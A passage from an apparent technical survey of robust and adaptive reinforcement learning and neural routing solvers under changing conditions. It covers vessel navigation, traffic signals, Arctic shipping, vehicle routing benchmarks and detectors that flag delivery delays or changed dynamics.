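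The threshold is the largest increase in average travel time that the planner will accept at one decision in exchange for a steadier trip. In the earlier airport example, the steadier route was 5 minutes slower on average, so a planner with a threshold above 5 minutes chooses it. That is the right choice if the driver has 70 minutes, but not if the driver has only 50.

*R2L* (2025) avoids this by maximising the probability that the return exceeds a chosen level. For a route, exceeding that level can mean arriving before a deadline, as in the method of Cao and colleagues.

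None of these rules alone protects against a shift. If a parade later makes the crossing take 10 units instead of at most 2, the learned distribution is as out of date as a learned average.

### A vessel with noisy sensors

*Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas for an uncrewed surface vessel. In the simulator, the vessel must reach a goal past six obstacles and four vortices whose currents it does not know in advance. It observes its own velocity, the goal's position and laser reflections from obstacles, all with random noise.

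Their method, DRIQN, builds on a distributional method called IQN (implicit quantile network). It sorts the vessel's recorded experience into groups by type of noise, and trains the network to reduce the loss on the worst group:

min over θ of max over j of L_j(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_j for the average error in its predicted returns on group j. Each update combines the gradients from all the groups, weighted by the solution to a small optimisation problem. Only the last layer of the network uses this combined gradient. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to every layer, the success rate at the highest noise level fell from 42% to 22%.

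The main tests used two kinds of noise at three levels, with nine training runs for each method. IQN was the runner-up:

| Noise level | Reached the goal: DRIQN | Reached the goal: IQN | Collided: DRIQN | Collided: IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42% | 37% | 55% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 37% | 37% |

The paper's abstract reports a 13.51% improvement in success rate and a 12.28% reduction in collisions, but no single version of DRIQN achieved both. The first figure is the relative gain from 37% to 42%, which is 5 percentage points. The second comes from a different version, which collided in 50% of trials and reached the goal in only 30%.

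The adaptive version adjusts its caution to the distance of the nearest obstacle. It had a lower success rate than the plain version at every noise level. The same was true for IQN, whose success rate at the lowest noise level fell from 61% to 46% with adaptation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise distorting the estimates the adjustment depends on. An adaptive policy can therefore do worse than a fixed one when its observations are poor.

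The gains from DRIQN are modest, and even with the least noise the vessel failed in more than a third of trials. Minimising the worst group's prediction error does not limit how badly the worst voyage can go. The vessel trained on the same kinds of sensor noise it met in the trials, so the results do not show how it would handle stronger currents or a new kind of storm.

### Memory, estimated parameters and latent variables

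Researchers have three main ways of letting a policy infer conditions that it cannot observe.

The simplest way to make a policy adaptive is to give it memory. During training, a recurrent network learns which past events matter. Designers don't have to list the conditions that might change, but it can be hard to find out what the network has inferred.

Another way to adapt is to estimate specific parameters, such as how quickly cars accelerate on a wet road. The policy can receive the estimates as inputs, or engineers can enter them in the simulator and train the policy further. Engineers can also check the estimates against measurements. This method misses any change that the chosen parameters don't capture.

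The third way gives the policy a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that a second network computes from recent experience. The policy becomes π(a | s, z). The numbers have no meaning assigned in advance, so they could represent the strength of the wind, the habits of a particular captain, or something the state already contains.

A small example shows what inference can gain. Suppose a mountain pass takes 4 hours on a clear day and 8 in snow, a valley road always takes 5, and it snows on 20% of days. The policy cannot see the pass, but the road leading to the fork is slow on 80% of snowy days and 10% of clear ones. If that road is slow, the probability of snow rises to

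(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2/3.

The pass would then take 6 hours 40 minutes on average, so the policy should choose the valley. If the road is not slow, the probability of snow falls to about 5%, and the pass is better.

| Policy | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: always the valley | 5.0 hours | 5 hours |
| Always the pass | 4.8 hours | 8 hours |
| Infers snow from the first road | 4.4 hours | 8 hours |
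| Receives an accurate snow report | 4.2 hours | 5 hours |

The inferring policy gets two thirds of the saving that a perfect report would bring. On 4% of days, though, it snows but the first road is not slow, so the truck still gets stuck for 8 hours. An operator who cannot tolerate an 8-hour trip needs the cautious policy or a snow report.

### Latent context in Arctic shipping

A latent variable can also add nothing to what the planner already observes. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues tested this in *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, from July to October each year between 2016 and 2024. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour. A planner can then optimise that reward under new conditions, such as when the ice has moved.

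The study compared three models. The first learned a single reward for all ships as a weighted sum of features such as wind, waves, ice and distance to the destination. The second replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The third added a latent variable for each ship, which another network inferred from three of that ship's other voyages. Earlier studies often compared the third kind of model with the first, so they could not separate the benefit of the latent variable from that of the neural network.

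The main test used 41 ships that were not in the training data. The table converts the published log-likelihoods into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to a ship's actual next move:

| Model | Probability of the actual move |
|---|---|
| Random choice among possible moves | 15% |
| Weighted sum, same for all ships | 17% |
| Neural network, same for all ships | 22% |
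| Neural network with a latent variable for each ship | 20% |
| Imitation of recorded moves, no memory | 28% |
| Imitation with memory of the current voyage | 44% |

With every ship counted equally, the neural network raised the likelihood by 50.9% over the weighted sum, and adding the latent variable then lowered it by 16.5%.

The latent variable did not help on later months either. A separate test used 168 voyages held back from the final months of the data, mostly by ships that were also in the training data. The shared neural network again came first, the latent version second and the weighted sum last. A simpler test on ice-free voyages in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, with fewer features and one training run per model, gave a similar result. The latent variable lowered the likelihood in that test by 12.8% on ships absent from the training data and by 12.5% on later months.

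Changing the latent variable alone altered the reward 60% as much as changing the whole state and action did. But much of what the variable held was information about the ship that the model already received. Differences between ships came mainly from the routes they sailed and the ice they met, both of which the state described. Once Vaidheeswaran and colleagues allowed for the route, most of the variation between ships disappeared. Hiding the ship's recorded attributes from the models should have left information for the latent variable to supply, but the variable was still not useful.

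Before building such a model, they recommend measuring how much behaviour differs between ships after accounting for everything the planner observes, and adding a latent variable only if substantial differences remain.

The result concerns differences between ships. The latent variable stayed fixed for each ship, so the study did not test whether a planner could infer a gale or thickening ice during a voyage. The models also could not choose speed, although ships differed mainly in speed. Memory within a voyage helped, which is compatible with models inferring changing conditions. But part of the benefit may arise because ships tend to keep their heading, and only the models with memory have information about the ship's earlier direction.

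The weighted sum predicted moves worst but produced the most realistic complete routes, while routes computed directly from the two neural rewards were 12 to 14 times too long. The neural rewards worked better for training new policies, which reached the destination in about 59% of test voyages with either neural reward and about 18% with the weighted sum. The latent variable made no difference to either result.

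### Sim2Signal and traffic signals in rain and snow

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of cautious and adaptive methods in *Sim2Signal*, a study of traffic signal control. They trained controllers in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They adjusted the simulators until an unchanged controller gave nearly the same travel times in both, then altered one thing at a time in SUMO. Their 3,760 runs covered 18 methods, 33 altered settings and two learned controllers, DQN and PressLight. The ten road networks, with 1 to 16 signals each, came from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China.

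| What changed | Settings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 16 | Noisy counts, failed detectors, detectors that see only 10 metres |
| Execution of actions | 9 | Signals that change 20 to 60 seconds late, rules that forbid some changes |
| Transitions | 4 | Light loads, heavy loads, rain, snow |
| Rewards | 4 | More weight on efficiency, emissions, fairness or safety |

Each kind of change made the unaltered controllers perform worse, and delayed signals usually worsened performance the most. Delays were also among the easiest problems to fix. At the single signal in Tempe, a 20-second delay raised the average trip with DQN from about 150 seconds to 516. Further training with the delay reduced it only to 509 seconds, but a method that predicted the traffic at the time the signal would change reduced it to 167.

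The methods that recovered most tended to estimate what had changed, such as the true vehicle count behind a noisy reading. Methods that trained the controller to be insensitive to the change generally recovered less. When the reward changed, only the method that estimated the new reward's weights did better than doing nothing, and the other two did worse. There were exceptions, such as when rules forbade certain signal changes. The best method in that case was randomised training combined with a filter that replaced each forbidden choice with the best permitted one.

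Weather was another exception. The rain and snow settings changed how simulated drivers behave:

| | Normal | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 2.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Braking (m/s²) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Time gap to the car in front (seconds) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Delay in moving off (seconds) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Randomised training drew new values for acceleration, braking and three other properties in every episode. Parameter estimation inferred the same five properties from traffic in the test simulator and continued training with the estimates. The table gives average travel times in seconds for the DQN controller:

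| Network and number of signals | Rain: unchanged | Rain: randomised | Rain: estimated | Snow: unchanged | Snow: randomised | Snow: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 | 167 | 165 | 167 | 1,179 | 244 | 214 |
| Tempe, 16 | 107 | 101 | 108 | 142 | 132 | 137 |
| Bullhead City, 1 | 2,147 | 137 | 136 | 2,187 | 152 | 146 |
| Bullhead City, 3 | 156 | 150 | 143 | 165 | 157 | 166 |
| Cologne, 1 | 218 | 189 | 203 | 304 | 263 | 246 |
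| Cologne, 3 | 181 | 162 | 181 | 257 | 266 | 251 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 | 122 | 134 | 108 | 276 | 173 | 161 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 | 140 | 129 | 122 | 305 | 179 | 180 |
| Hangzhou, 1 | 216 | 162 | 149 | 309 | 264 | 228 |
| Hangzhou, 16 | 442 | 388 | 390 | 442 | 401 | 403 |

Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that estimation and randomisation recovered about the same amount when transitions changed. Across both controllers, estimation gave shorter trips in 23 of the 40 rain and snow cases and randomisation in 17. The comparison gave estimation an advantage, because it could use 100 hours of simulated traffic under the new conditions, while randomised training used none. An operator who had to collect 100 hours of real traffic data in snow might not have the controller ready before the snow melted.

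Randomisation did this well even though its training range barely covered snow. It sampled acceleration and braking separately, and going by the published settings, only about one training episode in 200 had both as low as in the snow test.

The two approaches differed more in how badly they failed. Randomisation lengthened trips in 7 of the 40 cases, by up to two minutes, while estimation never lengthened them by more than about 3 seconds. Randomised training of PressLight on the three-signal network in Bullhead City cut the average trip from 1,004 seconds to 178 in snow, but raised it from 175 to 255 in rain. An operator who tested the controller only in snow would have adopted it without knowing that it lengthened trips in rain.

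Other changes produced similar reversals. With slightly noisy vehicle counts, the unchanged DQN controller at the single signal in Ingolstadt averaged 40 seconds a trip, while the randomised one averaged 108 seconds. When detectors failed completely, even the best mitigation method often left traffic slower than no mitigation. Mitigation most often did harm on quiet networks, where the unchanged controller had lost little performance.

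A fixed timetable is also a useful comparison, because it needs no training and uses no sensor data. In snow, it beat the unchanged DQN controller on five of the ten networks. At the single signal in Ingolstadt, it averaged 113 seconds, better than any learned controller with or without mitigation.

These results come from one simulator used in place of the real world, so they show how methods cope with changes that researchers chose and could describe exactly. Each case used a single training seed, and a small difference in timing can cause gridlock at a congested junction. That may explain why rain raised the average trip at the single signal in Bullhead City to 2,147 seconds with DQN but 141 with PressLight. Each method's score was the average of its five best checkpoints under the test conditions, which favours methods whose results vary during training. The benchmark changed one condition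 at a time and left out pedestrians and lane closures. Its simulated snow made drivers slower to start and stop but left their maximum speed at 48 kilometres an hour, whereas real drivers also slow down in snow.

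## Neural routing solvers on unfamiliar problems

A neural routing solver is a neural network that takes a whole delivery problem as input and outputs the complete route before the vehicle leaves. Anything missing from that input cannot affect the route.

### How a solver builds and learns a tour

Most solvers add one stop at a time. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each stop's map coordinates and order size into a list of numbers. The second part, the decoder, combines these lists with the starting point and the current stop, and gives every remaining stop a probability. The solver moves to the most probable stop and repeats the process until it has visited them all. It rules out stops that it has already visited and orders that no longer fit in the vehicle. The probability of a whole tour is the product of these choices:

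p(tour) = p(stop 1) × p(stop 2 | stop 1) × p(stop 3 | stops 1 and 2) × …

AM and POMO, two widely used solvers, learn by trial and error on generated problems, each with, for example, 100 customers placed uniformly at random in a square. For each problem, POMO builds 100 tours, one starting from each customer, and training makes the choices in shorter-than-average tours more likely. A third solver, LEHD, learns to imitate tours known to be good. It also reprocesses the remaining customers before every choice, while AM and POMO do most of their processing once, before the first choice.

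Training a solver takes a huge number of problems. Yi and colleagues, whose benchmark of 179 test sets appeared earlier, trained each of their solvers on 65 million problems, all generated the same way. A solver can exploit any regularity that holds across those problems, even one that fails when customers are clustered in towns.

A new problem can differ from the training problems in several ways:

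| What changes | Example | How it reaches the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Customers live in clusters | Coordinates |
| Size | 1,000 stops instead of 100 | Number of stops |
| Demand or capacity | Orders fill more of the vehicle | Order size divided by capacity |
| Time windows | Customers want narrower delivery slots | Earliest and latest times |
| Travel times | Snow slows a bridge | Travel-time matrix, if the solver uses one |

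Weather and traffic affect a routing problem mainly through the travel-time matrix, which lists the time from every stop to every other stop. AM, POMO and LEHD normally work from coordinates and straight-line distances, so they output the same route whether a bridge is clear or covered in snow. Yang and Fan's time-dependent solver, by contrast, received travel times for the whole day. Fuel prices matter only if the objective includes fuel cost.

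### Larger problems and new layouts

Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, tested layout and size together. Their main solvers were trained on travelling salesman problems with 100 evenly spread stops. The table gives the optimality gap on seven layouts, measured against Concorde, a conventional exact solver. The expansion layout pushes stops away from a line, explosion leaves a hole in the map, and implosion crowds stops towards one point.

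| Layout | POMO, 100 stops | POMO, 1,000 stops | LEHD, 100 stops | LEHD, 1,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (evenly spread) | 0.85% | 51.84% | 0.57% | 3.21% |
| Grid | 0.90% | 39.61% | 0.56% | 3.56% |
| Implosion | 0.87% | 50.52% | 0.59% | 7.96% |
| Explosion | 2.12% | 52.55% | 0.63% | 3.83% |
| Mixed | 4.77% | 55.75% | 1.03% | 4.49% |
| Expansion | 4.59% | 56.92% | 5.16% | 5.58% |
| Clustered | 7.00% | 66.42% | 1.49% | 9.58% |

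Most of POMO's loss on large clustered problems comes from their size. Going from 100 to 1,000 evenly spread stops adds 51 percentage points to its gap, and clustering those 1,000 stops adds another 15. Anyone who tested POMO only on large clustered problems could wrongly blame the clusters for the whole 66%. POMO also does worse on smaller problems, with a gap of 5.27% on 20 evenly spread stops.

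Clustering hurts LEHD more on larger problems, adding about 1 percentage point to LEHD's gap with 100 stops but more than 6 with 1,000. The pattern is clearer in delivery problems with limited vehicle capacity, where Askari and colleagues measured the gap against HGS, a conventional search program. When customers were evenly spread, LEHD's gap was 4.18% with 100 customers and 4.02% with 1,000, so size alone did not widen the gap. When customers were clustered, it rose from 5.05% to 10.84%. POMO's gap on evenly spread customers rose from 2.98% to 302%, making its routes about four times as long as those from HGS.

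Each solver had a single attempt in these tests. POMO normally builds tours from many starting points and keeps the shortest, so it would do better in ordinary use. The expansion results look inconsistent across sizes, because LEHD's gap falls from 5.16% with 100 stops to 1.52% with 200, so the test sets may differ in more than the number of stops.

### What solvers learn from evenly spread customers

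AM and POMO learned to build routes in a nearly fixed pattern. Askari and colleagues tracked the order of stops and found that POMO tends to sweep clockwise around its starting point and AM anticlockwise. Both repeatedly move between the outer edge of the map and its interior. This works well enough when customers are evenly spread, since there is always another stop nearby in the direction of the sweep. When customers live in separate towns, the same pattern takes the vehicle out of a town before it has finished there, and it has to come back.

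Rotating the map exposes the same weakness. A rotation does not change the length of the best tour, so a solver that had learned only the problem's geometry would do equally well at every angle. Askari and colleagues tried six angles on clustered problems with 100 stops. The difference between a solver's best and worst gaps averaged 2.4 points for LEHD, 11.6 for POMO and 80 for AM. On evenly spread stops, the layout used in training, the difference was below 5 points for all three, so the problem would have been largely hidden in tests on that layout.

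LEHD plans further ahead than POMO. A simple classifier could predict the stop after next from LEHD's internal numbers with about 80% accuracy, and those numbers still held some information about stops four or five steps away. In another experiment, Askari and colleagues replaced the network's internal description of the starting point with that of a stop in nearly the opposite direction. LEHD then tended to visit the remaining stops in reverse order, which suits a tour that must end somewhere else. The same swap hardly changed POMO's order.

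Training data can change the order in which a solver visits stops. Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered problems, and it began to sweep within each cluster before moving to the next. With 100 stops, its gap on clustered problems fell from 7.00% to 2.61%, but its gap on evenly spread ones rose from 0.85% to 3.18%. Retraining LEHD the same way raised its gap on 100 evenly spread stops only from 0.57% to 0.85%. With 1,000 stops, retraining cut LEHD's gap on every layout, from 9.58% to 2.76% on clustered stops and from 3.21% to 1.76% on evenly spread ones. Askari and colleagues suggest that training on clusters teaches the network to break a large problem into smaller ones, though they did not test this directly.

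### Training on more layouts or changing the network

Many researchers have concluded that solvers need more varied training. Multi-distribution training applies the idea of domain randomisation to whole delivery problems. In its basic form, it minimises the average cost over several layouts, which can be weighted differently. Some methods borrow the worst-case objectives of cautious policies and concentrate on the layouts where the solver does badly. Others deliberately alter problems to find ones the solver gets wrong. AMDKD trains several teacher networks, each on one layout, and then trains a single student to imitate them all.

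Yi and colleagues dispute the premise. Their solver, MixRoute, is POMO with one part of the network replaced, and it trains only on evenly spread customers. The replaced part is normalisation, which follows each main processing step and keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. It subtracts an average and divides by a measure of spread. The choice of average determines what information survives:

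- Instance normalisation averages each feature over all the stops in one problem.
- Layer normalisation averages over all the features of one stop.
- Batch normalisation averages each feature over many problems, and normally keeps the averages from training for later use.

A feature might take the values 2, 4 and 6 at three stops in one problem, and 20, 40 and 60 in another. Instance normalisation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the tenfold difference disappears. Batch normalisation with averages from problems like the first turns the second set into about 10, 22 and 34. These values show that the second problem is unusual, but they are far outside the range the network usually processes.

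POMO uses instance normalisation. MixRoute calculates all three versions and blends them:

output = (1 − α)x + α(g₁x_instance + g₂x_layer + g₃x_batch)

x is the list of numbers for one stop, and α is a learned setting between 0 and 1. The weights g₁, g₂ and g₃ add up to 1. A small extra network sets them separately for each stop, using that stop's numbers and the average over the whole problem, so the blend can change from one problem to the next without retraining.

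The benchmark's 179 test settings consist of 54 for the travelling salesman problem, 64 for deliveries with limited capacity and 61 that add time windows to those deliveries. They vary customer locations, demand, vehicle capacity and time windows, but not weather, live traffic or fuel prices. Every problem has 100 customers. The table gives average gaps against LKH3 for deliveries with limited capacity. A negative gap means the solver found shorter routes than LKH3.

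| Test problems | POMO | POMO trained with AMDKD | MixRoute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | −0.93% | −0.83% | −1.03% |
| Clusters | 3.25% | 2.37% | 1.82% |
| Rings | 7.11% | 1.13% | −0.87% |
| Stripes | 8.30% | 1.77% | 1.13% |
| Changed demand | 1.49% | 1.87% | 1.24% |
| Changed capacity | 8.34% | 5.53% | 3.36% |
| Average of all 12 groups | 2.83% | 1.41% | 0.72% |

MixRoute also had the lowest average gap on the travelling salesman problem, at 0.87%, compared with 1.05% for AMDKD and 1.70% for POMO. Its lead over POMO on rings and stripes comes largely from two extreme layouts. When all the customers lay on a thin ring, POMO's gap was 43% and MixRoute's was −3%. When three quarters of them lay on one narrow line and the rest on another, POMO's gap was 51% and MixRoute's was 1.6%.

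About nine tenths of MixRoute's improvement over POMO on unfamiliar delivery problems came with the switch from instance to batch normalisation, rather than with mixing. Yi and colleagues also tested POMO with batch normalisation alone, which cut its average gap over the 11 groups of problems from 3.17% to 1.06%. MixRoute's gap was 0.88%. They also found that MixRoute's average internal numbers moved much more than POMO's on unfamiliar layouts. They do not claim that this movement causes the better routes, and POMO's instance normalisation holds that average nearly constant by design.

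Solvers still benefit from training on the kind of change they will face. When vehicle capacity rose from the 50 units used in training to 250, POMO's gap was 27.5% and MixRoute's was 8.8%. A version of LEHD trained on varied capacities and time windows had a gap of 0.8%. When most customers were in a single cluster, AMDKD's gap was 1.73% and MixRoute's was 2.44%. When the length of the delivery windows changed, MixRoute's gap was 12.6% and ordinary POMO's was 7.7%.

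An operator could combine the two remedies by changing the normalisation and training on varied problems, but Yi and colleagues trained MixRoute on only one distribution, so the value of the combination is unknown. On CVRPLIB, a public library of delivery problems with up to 1,000 customers, MixRoute cut POMO's average gap from 11.8% to 7.9%, though the remaining gap is still large.

### Travel times from real roads

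On a road network, coordinates alone don't determine travel time. Two customers on opposite banks of a river may be 200 metres apart but a 20-minute drive from each other, and a one-way street can make the trip back longer than the trip there. In *RRNCO*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built training and test problems from the roads of 100 cities, with separate matrices for distance and time in each direction.

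To build its first description of a stop, their network samples some of the other stops instead of using the full distance matrix. The chance of drawing each stop is proportional to 1 divided by its distance. If there are three other stops, 1, 2 and 4 kilometres away, their chances on each draw are 57%, 29% and 14%. The network combines the sampled distances with the stop's coordinates, and a learned weight sets how much each counts. Later layers use the distance, travel time and compass direction between every pair of stops to set how strongly one stop influences another. Each stop has two descriptions, one for trips that leave it and one for trips that arrive.

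Son and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on this benchmark. Their road data come from OpenStreetMap, a public map that records roads and speed limits but not live traffic. The solver can accept a matrix for a snowy morning, but a benchmark built from this map does not test whether the solver would perform well with one.

An earlier approach prepares for delays by giving the solver a range of travel times for each road. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Robust Routing Problem with Uncertain Travel Times* (2024), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues looked for the tour with the lowest maximum regret, where regret is how much longer a tour takes than the best tour under the same travel times. A tour's regret is highest when every road on it takes its longest time and every other road takes its shortest. In their four-stop example, one tour takes 22 units of time under those conditions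 and the best tour takes 14, so the first tour's maximum regret is 8.

Finding the best alternative means solving a second routing problem for every tour the network tries in training. To save time, Xiao and colleagues estimate the length of the best tour with another neural solver, trained beforehand. If the estimate is longer than the true best tour, the regret looks too small, and risky tours look safer than they are. However, the finished solver was faster than the conventional methods they compared it with.

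They also limit the number of roads that can be slow at once to Γ. Their rule slows the Γ roads on the tour with the longest maximum travel times. This can miss the worst case, because a road that always takes 10 minutes would rank ahead of one that takes anywhere from 1 to 9, although only the second can cause a delay.

*JAMPR+/L2D* (Soroka and Meshcheryakov, 2026) adapts a solver to real delivery data from ORTEC, a logistics software company, with travel times derived from traffic. The system divides a large problem into groups of at most 50 stops, routes each group with a neural solver and joins the results. It had trained for 14 days on artificial problems. On ORTEC problems with 200 stops, its routes had a gap of about 2%.

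To close the gap, Soroka and Meshcheryakov retrained only the network's masks, small sets of numbers that multiply the probability of each possible next stop. Suppose the network gives two stops probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the masks multiply them by 0.2 and 0.9. After rescaling, the probabilities are 25% and 75%, so the vehicle visits the second stop before the first. Retraining the masks on a million ORTEC problems took about 10 minutes, and the gap fell to 0%.

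Soroka and Meshcheryakov measured the 0% gap against the best solution that any of the compared methods found, so the routes matched the best competitor but were not necessarily optimal. The training and test problems also came from the same competition. The result is good evidence that a solver can adapt to a new region's typical travel times with modest resources. Adapting to a sudden storm is harder, because there aren't a million examples of that morning's traffic to train on.

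### Comparison with conventional solvers

A conventional solver is not trained, so it has no training distribution that new costs could fall outside. If snow doubles the travel time across a bridge, the operator changes two entries in the matrix, one for each direction, and runs the program again. The operator can account for a new fuel price the same way if the matrix holds costs in dollars, as in the two-route example. A neural solver that reads a matrix can also accept new costs without retraining, but its routes may get worse if those costs differ enough from the ones it was trained on. Even multiplying every cost by the same number, which leaves the best route unchanged, could affect the output of a network that does not rescale its input.

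*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of solver on 228 travelling salesman problems from public libraries, with up to 100,000 stops. Nearest neighbour drives to the closest remaining stop each time. Random insertion takes the stops in random order and puts each one where it lengthens the tour least. DRHG is a neural method that repeatedly rebuilds parts of a finished tour.

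| Method | Average gap | Problems solved | Average time with 10,000 stops or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25.88% | 228 | 23 seconds |
| LEHD (neural) | 16.19% | 186 | 23 minutes |
| Random insertion | 14.12% | 228 | 9 seconds |
| L2R (neural) | 8.06% | 228 | 2.6 minutes |
| DRHG (neural) | 1.71% | 228 | 50 minutes |
| LKH-3, tuned | 0.02% | 228 | 3 hours |

LEHD did worse than random insertion, a very simple rule. The table's average overstates LEHD's performance because it leaves out the 42 problems on which the solver ran out of memory, took too long or produced a tour more than twice the best known length. On evenly spread problems with 1,000 stops, LEHD had easily beaten random insertion, with a gap of 3.1% against 13.1%. Ba and colleagues attribute such reversals to narrow training data rather than to a basic limit of neural networks.

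The neural solvers' main advantage is speed on very large problems. With fewer than 1,000 stops, tuned LKH-3 took about 9 seconds to find tours within 0.005% of the best known length, while L2R took 1.6 seconds and its tours were 5.9% longer than the best known. A haulier planning the next day's rounds can wait 9 seconds for the shorter tours. All the library problems use straight-line distances, so they test layout and size but not traffic.

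Soroka and Meshcheryakov are more favourable to neural solvers, reporting that JAMPR+/L2D beat HGS in about 85% of cases on problems with time windows and 200 to 1,000 stops. Ba and colleagues did not test that system, but they warn that many published wins over conventional solvers depend on weak baselines or unfavourable settings. In their own tests, AILS-II, the best conventional program for deliveries with limited capacity, had an average gap of 0.68%, compared with 8.48% for L2R, the best neural solver that completed all 110 problems.

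Conventional programs, by contrast, are hard to adapt to new rules. Soroka and Meshcheryakov found no public version of HGS that handles pickups, deliveries, several depots and time windows together, and adding such a rule usually means rewriting its code. Their solver handles different combinations of these rules by switching masks on or off. That flexibility is of little use to a haulier whose rules stay the same while the weather and traffic change, so a conventional solver with an up-to-date matrix is the safer choice in that case.

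## Detecting a change during operation and falling back

A conventional solver can route trucks around a snowy bridge only if someone has updated its matrix. An operator therefore needs a way to notice when conditions change and a safe way to carry on or stop afterwards.

### What a running planner can monitor

If snow falls on a mountain pass overnight, a weather report can warn the operator before the truck leaves. An error in the predicted travel time appears only after the truck has driven a snowy road, and the operator learns the full cost only when the trip ends. A planner can also estimate its own uncertainty each time it chooses an action.

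| What the operator monitors | Earliest warning | A harmful change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, such as weather, traffic speeds and fuel prices | Before departure | A new weight limit on a bridge, if nobody reports it |
| Errors in predicted travel time or fuel use | After the first affected road | A higher fuel price, which alters neither |
| The planner's uncertainty | When it chooses an action | Snow, if its observations leave out the weather |
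| Realised cost | After the trip | A new road that would have been faster |

Monitoring conditions usually gives the earliest warning, but many of those warnings are unnecessary. In the two-route example, even a large rise in the fuel price could leave the best route unchanged.

Prediction errors reveal a slow road whether the cause is snow, roadworks or an accident. They can also cancel out, as when a tailwind offsets the extra fuel that a failing engine burns. A policy that infers current conditions from recent experience can use the same errors to adjust its actions, but the operator still needs an alarm for changes the policy cannot handle.

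A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ. Their agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right if their training data all lacked the same conditions. For example, five networks trained only on fuel prices between $0.80 and $1.20 would probably all pick route A at $1.80, even if route B is cheaper at that price.

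Realised cost measures what the operator pays, but it is slow to reveal rare problems. If the daily chance of a closed pass rises from 2% to 10%, there is still a 12% chance of no closures in the next 20 days.

An operator can detect more changes by combining these signals, but an alarm still does not identify the cause, a problem that Wibowo and colleagues leave unsolved.

### A cumulative-sum detector for late arrivals

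One late truck is weak evidence of a change, and a long-run average shifts only after many trips. A cumulative-sum detector adds up small excess delays across trips and signals a change when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose trucks normally arrive 5 minutes later than predicted, on average. After each trip, the detector updates its score:

new score = max(0, old score + delay − 5 − 2)

The 2 is an allowance for ordinary variation. While the average delay stays at 5 minutes, the allowance tends to pull the score back towards zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 10. If the average delay rises to 9 minutes, the score grows by about 9 − 5 − 2 = 2 a trip, so the alarm comes after roughly five trips:

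| Trip after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in minutes | 8 | 12 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Score | 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

With an alarm level of 5, the alarm would have come on the second trip, but a single 12-minute delay on an ordinary day would also set it off. A level of 10 requires a 17-minute delay if the score starts at zero.

The next table shows approximate averages for this trade-off, assuming that delays are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 minutes.

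| Alarm level | Trips to detect a rise to 9 minutes | Trips between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 70 |
| 20 | 10 | 930 |

The right level depends on the size of the fleet. Twenty trucks that each make two trips a day produce 40 delays a day. At level 10 they would cause a false alarm about every two days, and at level 20 about every three weeks. The higher level would still detect the change within a day. A haulier with one truck would wait five days for those ten trips, and might accept more false alarms to detect the change sooner.

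Delays within a fleet are rarely independent, though. One accident can hold up ten trucks and push the score past any of these levels in an hour. Entering the fleet's average delay once each morning would reduce the problem, but the operator would have to set a new allowance and alarm level for daily averages.

The allowance also determines which changes the detector finds easily. An allowance of 2 minutes suits a rise of about 4 minutes in the average delay. If the average rises by only 1 minute, the detector takes about 27 trips to reach an alarm level of 10, and an alarm that late is hard to tell from a false one.

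If the navigation software raises its predicted times as the roads get slower, the delay stays near 5 minutes and the alarm never sounds. The operator can avoid this by also comparing each trip with a prediction from a fixed model.

### Detecting changed dynamics from the order of states

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) presents a method that looks for changes in the order of the states a planner visits. The method treats each trip as a string of symbols and counts the edits needed to turn one string into another. It needs neither rewards nor a model of the environment.

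In the earlier example of the truck going to the port, the usual route runs from the depot through Upton and Marsh to the port, or D–U–M–P. If the truck finds the road beyond Marsh closed and turns back, its route becomes D–U–M–U–P. Inserting one U turns the first string into the second, so the distance between them is 1.

This count of insertions, deletions and substitutions is the Levenshtein distance. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two neighbouring symbols as one edit. Dynamic time warping stretches the sequences to line them up, which helps when two trips follow similar paths at different speeds. Lee and Shim tested ten such measures, including versions that convert a distance into a similarity score between 0 and 1. For each measure, they used Welch's t-test to check whether its average differed between trips before and after a change.

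The first test was a five-by-five maze. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Lee and Shim tested two policies, one that always took the same action in a given cell and one that sometimes varied its action. They kept each policy fixed, added random noise to the move probabilities at four levels and generated 1,000 episodes at each level, which gave eight changes to detect.

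The second test was CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. The test increased gravity in seven steps and the length of the pole in another seven, and compared each setting with the one before.

| Measure | Maze changes detected, out of 8 | CartPole changes detected, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping similarity | 8 | 14 |
| Damerau–Levenshtein similarity | 7 | 14 |
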